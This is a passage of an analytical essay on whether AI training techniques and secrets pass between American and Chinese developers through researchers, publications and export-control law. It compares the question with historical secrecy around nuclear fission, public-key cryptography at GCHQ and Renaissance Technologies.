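Before Yang Zhilin founded the Chinese company Moonshot in 2023, he studied at Tsinghua University, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers in the United States. His career shows that people carry skill and judgement to China, but much of what he learned at Carnegie Mellon was already public. Yao Shunyu is a better example for the argument about secrets. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that he was a top researcher at OpenAI before he joined the Chinese company Tencent, so he must have known things that OpenAI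 hadn't published. There is no public evidence that he passed any of them on, and he could be very useful to Tencent without doing so.

Researchers can also share knowledge with China long before moving there. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looks at prominent scientists who returned to China after working with Chinese institutions for years from abroad. Some had held university posts both in China and abroad. A closed AI company would be unlikely to allow a second job like that, so this route probably matters more for university research.

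### What stops moving first

Governments on both sides have made it harder for researchers to travel. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who still went had to report their plans and, when they returned, tell officials what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. Other press reports that spring said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

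Keeping DeepSeek's staff in China would protect very little information if the company's papers contained everything they knew. Whoever is keeping them there evidently thinks they know more than they have published, or fears that a foreign company will hire them. Either way, a Chinese company can publish very openly while its staff are much less free to share what they know in person.

Many Chinese researchers in the United States have trouble getting visas and are afraid to leave the country in case officials don't let them back in, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Some told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had taken and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

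*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) reports that Li, a researcher at the Singaporean institute RSIS, predicts a divided market in which famous scientists and founders may still have the money and contacts to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. This is plausible, because people can download a paper anywhere but usually learn practical skills by working beside someone who already has them.

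If Li is right, travel limits should slow the spread of a training pipeline more than the spread of a simple idea like Chinchilla. Mid-career engineers may know a pipeline best, so losing a few hundred of them could reduce the spread of know-how more than losing one famous scientist.

Most of this is too recent to show in the data. IANS notes that many of the researchers in Carnegie's study probably decided to study or work in the United States several years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts in research funding. If fewer Chinese students came to America, fewer people could carry American techniques home, but more of China's best researchers would already be at home and might discover the same techniques themselves.

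### What the law leaves free

Both governments treat published research differently from secrets. American export rules restrict the transfer of certain technologies to other countries. They also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country. For example, a chip company may need a licence before it shows some of its designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. Permanent residents are exempt.

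The rules don't apply to technology that is already public, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if scientists in the field ordinarily publish such work and the researchers haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. An American professor and her Chinese student can therefore develop a training method together and post it online without a licence. The fundamental research exemption doesn't cover a method that a closed developer intends to keep secret.

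In practice, export controls have done little to hinder closed developers, because the controls have traditionally covered things like chip designs rather than methods for training language models. A Chinese citizen at an American AI company could usually work on its secret techniques without an export licence. The main barrier has been the company's own rules about who may see what.

China proposed similar controls on 16 October 2026, when its commerce ministry listed 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it wants to prohibit or restrict (商务部, 2026). The list excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, anyone who transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, or licenses it for use abroad, must register first.

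The American exemption covers work that researchers intend to publish, but the Chinese one covers only work that is already public. DeepSeek's existing papers are therefore exempt, but its next release may not be. AsiaOne reports that the ministry also promised simpler licences for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if every open release were exempt. An academic paper doesn't clearly fall under any of the transactions that require registration, but a new open-weight model seems to, because its developer licenses people abroad to use it.

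By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites the account as saying that foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites and apps without export approval. Beijing wants more control over who can run the models abroad or take over the technology behind them.

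The strictest proposals cover a narrow group of systems. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. The article quotes no researcher who objects, though a state newspaper may be unlikely to quote one.

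### Does the wish to share outweigh loyalty?

If a scientist publishes with the approval of her employer and government, that doesn't show she would publish without it. Testing the claim about loyalty would require cases in which researchers wanted to share a technique and their government told them not to. So far, the best-known Chinese open developers have registered as the government asked, and the government has let them continue.

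The Chinese government has its own reasons to support openness. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply, and that this adoption produces useful data about the real world. Liang's hope that publishing will earn respect for China is also patriotic. As long as openness helps the country, a researcher can be both loyal and idealistic, and her behaviour won't show which motive is stronger.

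People sometimes take joint research as evidence of scientific loyalty across borders. In 2024, China was still the leading partner in AI research for the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025). A New York Times article reprinted in The Star reports that Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018. Microsoft has long had laboratories in China, so it approved and paid for part of this collaboration.

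The trend is less encouraging. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at an Australian university, as saying that joint work makes up a declining share of Chinese and American publications. The share can fall even if the number of joint papers grows. If joint papers rose from 100 to 120 while all papers doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, their share would fall from 10% to 6%. Chinese computer science has grown quickly enough that something like this could have happened. But the decline doesn't suggest that researchers are working together more closely in defiance of their governments.

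LeCun plays down the rivalry between countries, but a scientist on the organising committee of the 2026 NeurIPS conference wrote on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." Someone could hold that view and still want to publish everything, perhaps at a conference with Chinese organisers. But the statement suggests that people can belong to an international scientific community and still think in national terms.

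Fear of the law also changes what people do. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how American prosecutions of Chinese researchers frightened others, even though many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Respondents weren't asked whether they had stopped sharing ideas with colleagues in China. But researchers who fear investigation have good reason to avoid even legal conversations, which are one way tacit knowledge spreads.

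The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that papers cross borders, because most cross-border sharing has been legal and neither government has yet seriously tried to keep ordinary AI research from becoming public. If Beijing refused to let DeepSeek publish a new method, and the method appeared anyway or its inventors left the country, that would strongly support the argument.

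### Which way techniques flow

American companies can use the techniques DeepSeek publishes, but this doesn't help China learn what OpenAI is hiding. People who cite Chinese openness as proof that secrecy fails often overlook that the open publications come mainly from China, while the secrets in question are held by American companies.

Chinese openness could increase an American lead. Suppose closed American developers and open Chinese ones each discover techniques that double their efficiency in a year. If all the discoveries are different, the Americans can combine both sets and become four times as efficient, while the Chinese become only twice as efficient. If both sides discover the same things, both double their efficiency and the Americans gain nothing from the Chinese papers. The real situation is probably somewhere in between, but a company that keeps its own techniques secret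 can only benefit from reading everyone else's papers.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Chinese open-weight models because the models perform well and cost less. But a closed developer that borrowed a training method from a DeepSeek paper would have no reason to announce it, so Chinese techniques may be helping the leading American companies more than outsiders know.

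The public cases that might show closed American techniques reaching China are weaker than they first appear:

| Case | What reached China | Does it show that a closed technique reached a Chinese developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | A method its inventor had published | No, because it wasn't secret |
| o1 and R1 | News that large-scale reinforcement learning worked | No; DeepSeek published its own method, and there is no public sign of a leak |
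| Distillation from Claude | Model outputs, according to Anthropic | Not directly, because outputs can transfer abilities without revealing training methods |
| The files Ding took | None that his lawyer admits | No, if the lawyer is right that Ding never used or transferred them |
| Yao's move to Tencent | An OpenAI researcher's experience | Possibly, but nobody has shown which techniques he used there |

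American companies' secrets may still have reached China, since successful spying and what engineers remember leave little public evidence. But the clearest public examples involve published methods, paid access or a job move, and anyone who argues that researchers' ideals carry American secrets to China has to explain why.

American proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models wouldn't do much about such leaks, because they target technology coming into the country. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering trade blacklists, security warnings and perhaps an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative. A coalition of more than 20 big technology companies and an association of 200 small ones urged it not to restrict access. The restrictions could stop an American start-up from running Moonshot's Kimi, but the start-up's engineers could still read Moonshot's papers,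 and researchers in other countries would keep improving the models without them.

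## Three earlier attempts to keep research secret

Closed AI developers have hidden their methods for only a few years, and much of what happened inside them is still secret. The attempts to keep research secret on nuclear fission in the 1940s and public-key cryptography in the 1970s ended long ago, and governments have opened many of the files. Trading firms that hire scientists to predict markets still keep their research secret, but lawsuits and former employees have revealed some of how they do it. For each case, we can ask who wanted to publish, what stopped them, how long the secret lasted and how it got out.

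### The pact that Joliot refused

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, causing a chain reaction that might power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. By 1935, he was proposing that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*.

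On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

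Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing independently. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked Physical Review to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington promised their support.

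Joliot cabled back in early April that he wanted to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. His team also feared that others would publish first, and that without the credit it would struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. The team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as it knew, two refugees had proposed. An American press release had wrongly suggested that the Washington laboratory had already announced the French result.

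Only the first of these reasons is Merton's sharing norm. The fear of losing credit is also why Anna publishes in the worked example when she expects Ben to. Szilard answered that if Columbia kept its results secret, Joliot would have to do the same, because the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. Closed American AI developers have the same advantage over open Chinese ones. Columbia never tested this, because its physicists decided that secrecy was hopeless and published too.

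Joliot's next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The physicists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists continued. Szilard suggested to a government committee that young physicists who had not yet made their names should get extra salary for keeping their work secret. Stern later measured the reverse effect, in which scientists accepted lower salaries in return for being allowed to publish. The committee did nothing, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings told the physicists to organise their own censorship.

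Physicists began withholding papers on fission after two of their colleagues at Berkeley published an account, in June 1940, of how uranium turns into neptunium. The two had not realised that this was the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He expected to publish the sensitive ones eventually, with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit.

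Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but France was falling to the German army and Lawrence now felt that America was more or less at war. Physicists who cared about publishing gave it up without any law or extra pay, once they were frightened enough and could expect credit later.

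Physical Review received two papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941 but did not print them until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The editor had a list of 18 withheld papers and letters, and said that all the authors now favoured publication. By then the government had already described the bomb project in the Smyth Report, published days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

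One of the most valuable secrets was how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi and a student measured this in spring 1940, and their result meant that builders of a reactor could use ordinary carbon to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists made their own measurement later that year and got it wrong, so they gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. A rival can therefore fail to rediscover a secret even when it is a single number and they know which experiment to do.

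### What silence revealed

A young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing nuclear physics research. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Soviet intelligence had already heard of a possible bomb in September 1941. An AI developer that stopped publishing on one subject might give its rivals a similar clue. A company that publishes almost nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, reveals less by its silence on any one subject.

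The American government compartmentalised the Manhattan Project, so most of the roughly half a million people who worked on it before August 1945 did not know they were building a bomb. Information still leaked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) cites an official history that counts more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, mostly by accident. In 1943, investigators traced several sermons about the power of uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The official history attributes the staff's discretion largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers.

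The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) notes that at least four spies worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and that the public learned about the fourth only in 2019. In 1944, the project's security officials still believed they had prevented any substantial loss of information, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). An AI company that has found no serious theft could also be wrong to believe that none has happened.

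Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, was among the most valuable of these spies. Compartments did little to stop him because he worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he needed to understand the weapon to do his job. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, finds that most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction rather than for money. That supports the claim that ideals can defeat secrecy, but these were not the ideals of open science, since Fuchs gave the design to one government in secret and published nothing.

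### Four years with the design in hand

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested one. Even with this description, the Soviet Union took more than four years to test a nearly identical bomb, on 29 August 1949.

Soviet scientists had to check everything Fuchs told them because they couldn't be sure it was reliable, according to a review of the history in The New York Review of Books. They also had to find uranium, produce very pure graphite and build reactors. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the one that made plutonium for the bomb followed in June 1948. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed them more than physics did. The Americans and their allies had secretly bought 97% of the world's known uranium.

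Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. OSTI estimates at least 12 to 18 months. On that estimate, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from about four years to between five and five and a half. Wellerstein (2013), discussing his *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* with readers, was inclined to think that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb at about the same time anyway, because getting one depends mostly on resources.

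Stolen ideas can also mislead. The early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that Fuchs passed on were wrong. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists worked on a version of the American design until early 1954 without success. The first hydrogen bomb they tested, in 1953, was their own invention. A rival that steals an AI company's plans for next year's model takes a similar risk, since the company may drop many of them.

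The people who knew most about the bomb also overestimated how long others would need to build one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably take 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy, while Szilard guessed six. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information generally gave longer estimates. Groves was right about the industrial obstacles but did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force the economy to overcome them.

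Outsiders could work out some of the remaining secrets from what the government released. Physicists in Pennsylvania held seminars on the Smyth Report and tried to fill in what the censors had left out. By early 1946, they had a book manuscript that went well beyond the official limits, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. AI researchers similarly tried to work out what OpenAI had left out of its announcement of o1.

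### A discovery that GCHQ kept to itself

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to get a secret key safely from one to the other. Public-key cryptography removes that problem. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to giving post offices a supply of open padlocks. Anyone can lock a box with one, but only the owner has the key.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he didn't have the mathematics to build a practical system. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out the mathematics in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second method in 1974.

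Cocks's method is short enough to demonstrate with small numbers. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver also has a private number, 7, and calculates

31⁷ = 27,512,614,111,

which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. That is the original message. The private number works because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find it, so real systems use primes that are hundreds of digits long.

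Everyone at GCHQ who understood this could have disclosed it from memory, but as far as anyone knows, nobody did. Researchers outside GCHQ discovered it independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found Cocks's method in 1977, and it is now known by their initials, RSA.

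GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for about six years, Cocks's method for four and Williamson's for two. It hid for much longer that it had been first, and for two decades the three men watched other people become famous for their discovery. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him "you did more with it than we did", but revealed nothing else. GCHQ released Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after he died.

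GCHQ gained very little from keeping Cocks's method secret. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that the agency decided the method was too expensive to use at the time. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that it never understood the method's significance. Leaving a technique unused can help keep it secret for years, because outsiders have no product to examine.

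### The NSA against the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, was furious when Diffie and Hellman published. It accepted that they had seen no secret material, but an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* says the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified".

In July 1977, an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work. He warned that publishing a paper on cryptography could legally amount to exporting nuclear weapons (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Stanford's lawyers thought the researchers could publish but advised Hellman to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October. The students stood silently beside him while he spoke, and he asked the audience to treat the words as theirs (SciLogs, *The Professor vs. the NSA*).

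The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, like the one that covers nuclear weapons. The proposal was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Inman later came to think he should have worried less about the academics' work, according to Sean's *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (2015).

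This is the clearest example in the three cases of researchers publishing over the objections of people who wanted secrecy. But Hellman worked for a university that defended him, and he was publishing his own discovery. Cocks and Williamson had made the same discoveries inside an intelligence agency, and they kept quiet. An AI researcher at a closed developer is in Cocks's position, while one at a university or an open developer is in Hellman's.

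### Scientists who took the money

Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades using mathematical models, is the best-known example of the trading firms Aschenbrenner admired. Its founder, the mathematician James Simons, recruited from universities and from a research institute that employed codebreakers. One of his first hires was Leonard Baum, after whom a well-known algorithm was named. Simons's recruits could easily have had academic careers, and some already had them.

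Renaissance launched its main fund, Medallion, in 1988. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* reported that the fund had made about $55 billion over 28 years. Renaissance had roughly 300 employees, about 90 of them with doctorates, so the profits came to nearly $2 billion a year, or an average of about $6.5 million per employee. The fund was open to employees and hardly anyone else, so an employee who gave away the models would also have reduced the return on her own savings.

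Money may not be the whole explanation. Robert Frey, who worked at Renaissance from 1992 to 2004, told Bloomberg that Simons created an environment where it was easy to be creative. Renaissance seems to have offered its scientists high pay and some of the freedom that Stern's biologists gave up pay to get, but it didn't let them publish their findings.

Two physicists, Belopolsky and Volfbeyn, left Renaissance for a rival, Millennium Partners. In December 2003, Renaissance sued them, alleging that they had taken its trade secrets. They accused Renaissance of illegal trading, which it denied, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Simons Employees Say Firm Pursued Illegal Trades*. Millennium settled in 2007 by paying $20 million and firing both men, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), published by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath.

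The payment equaled about four days of Medallion's average profit, so the dismissals probably mattered more. They showed other employees that a rival might not protect them. But the dispute with Millennium took three and a half years. At the pace RAND cites, AI methods would become nearly 40 times as efficient in that time, so a stolen technique would be almost worthless by the end.

Many trading firms also use non-compete clauses, but Jane Street, another large firm, is well known for not using them. It sued Millennium in 2024 after two of its traders moved there, and claimed that its profits from one strategy had halved in March because a competitor was using the same strategy. The traders denied using confidential information and pointed out that they had no non-compete agreement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Traders Deny Stealing Secrets for Millennium*. Jane Street was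 in much the same position as an AI company in California, which can't enforce non-competes.

### How the cases compare with AI

| | Fission and the bomb | Public-key cryptography | Renaissance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | From a single number to a whole industry | A few lines of mathematics | A large trading system, with some ideas that people could remember |
| People inside | Half a million, most of whom didn't know the purpose | Apparently a small group | About 300 |
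| Outside interest | Intense among governments at war | Slight in 1970, growing by 1976 | Intense among rival firms |
| Reward for silence | Helping to win the war, and credit afterwards | A government job | A share of enormous profits |
| How long it lasted | Until August 1945 against Germany; the Soviet Union had the plutonium bomb's design before the first test | Two to six years | Since 1988, apart from anything that leavers took |
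| How it ended | Spies, then official publication | Independent discovery | It mostly hasn't |

Of the three, the atomic bomb is closest to AI in the number of people involved and the rivalry between states. Advanced chips also play a role somewhat like uranium's, since a technique is of little use to a country without enough chips. But uranium was harder to replace. A better technique can let an AI developer manage with a tenth of the computing power, while nobody has found a way to make a bomb with a tenth of the necessary material. The Manhattan Project also had no customers to serve, and most AI researchers care less about their employer's profits than the project's scientists cared about winning the war.

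Public-key cryptography resembles AI techniques that can be stated in a sentence, such as the Chinchilla result, because outsiders had the published work they needed to find the idea themselves. But very few people outside governments were working on cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands of well-paid researchers now work on much the same problems in AI. An AI technique as simple as Cocks's would probably not stay secret for four years if companies were using it. However, testing an idea about training large models can take more chips than most outsiders have, while anyone could test Cocks's idea with a pencil.

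Of the three, Renaissance is the most similar to a closed AI developer as an employer. Both are private companies that hire scientists who could have published elsewhere and can make them rich. Their businesses are less alike, because an AI company sells access to its models and has to keep raising money from investors who want to know what they are paying for. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect developers to keep their best models for their own use. A developer that did so would be more like Renaissance.

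Trading secrets also last because people who rediscover them profit from hiding them. If a second firm finds a profitable pattern in share prices, publishing it would attract more competitors and use up the profit. By contrast, an AI company that rediscovers a rival's technique may gain from publishing it, because doing so attracts recruits and customers and weakens the leader. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning method.

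Before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, he made his money with High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative trading fund. A trading fund that published its models would soon lose its advantage over other traders, but Liang says that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its methods. If that changed, his experience at High-Flyer would have taught him how to keep them secret.
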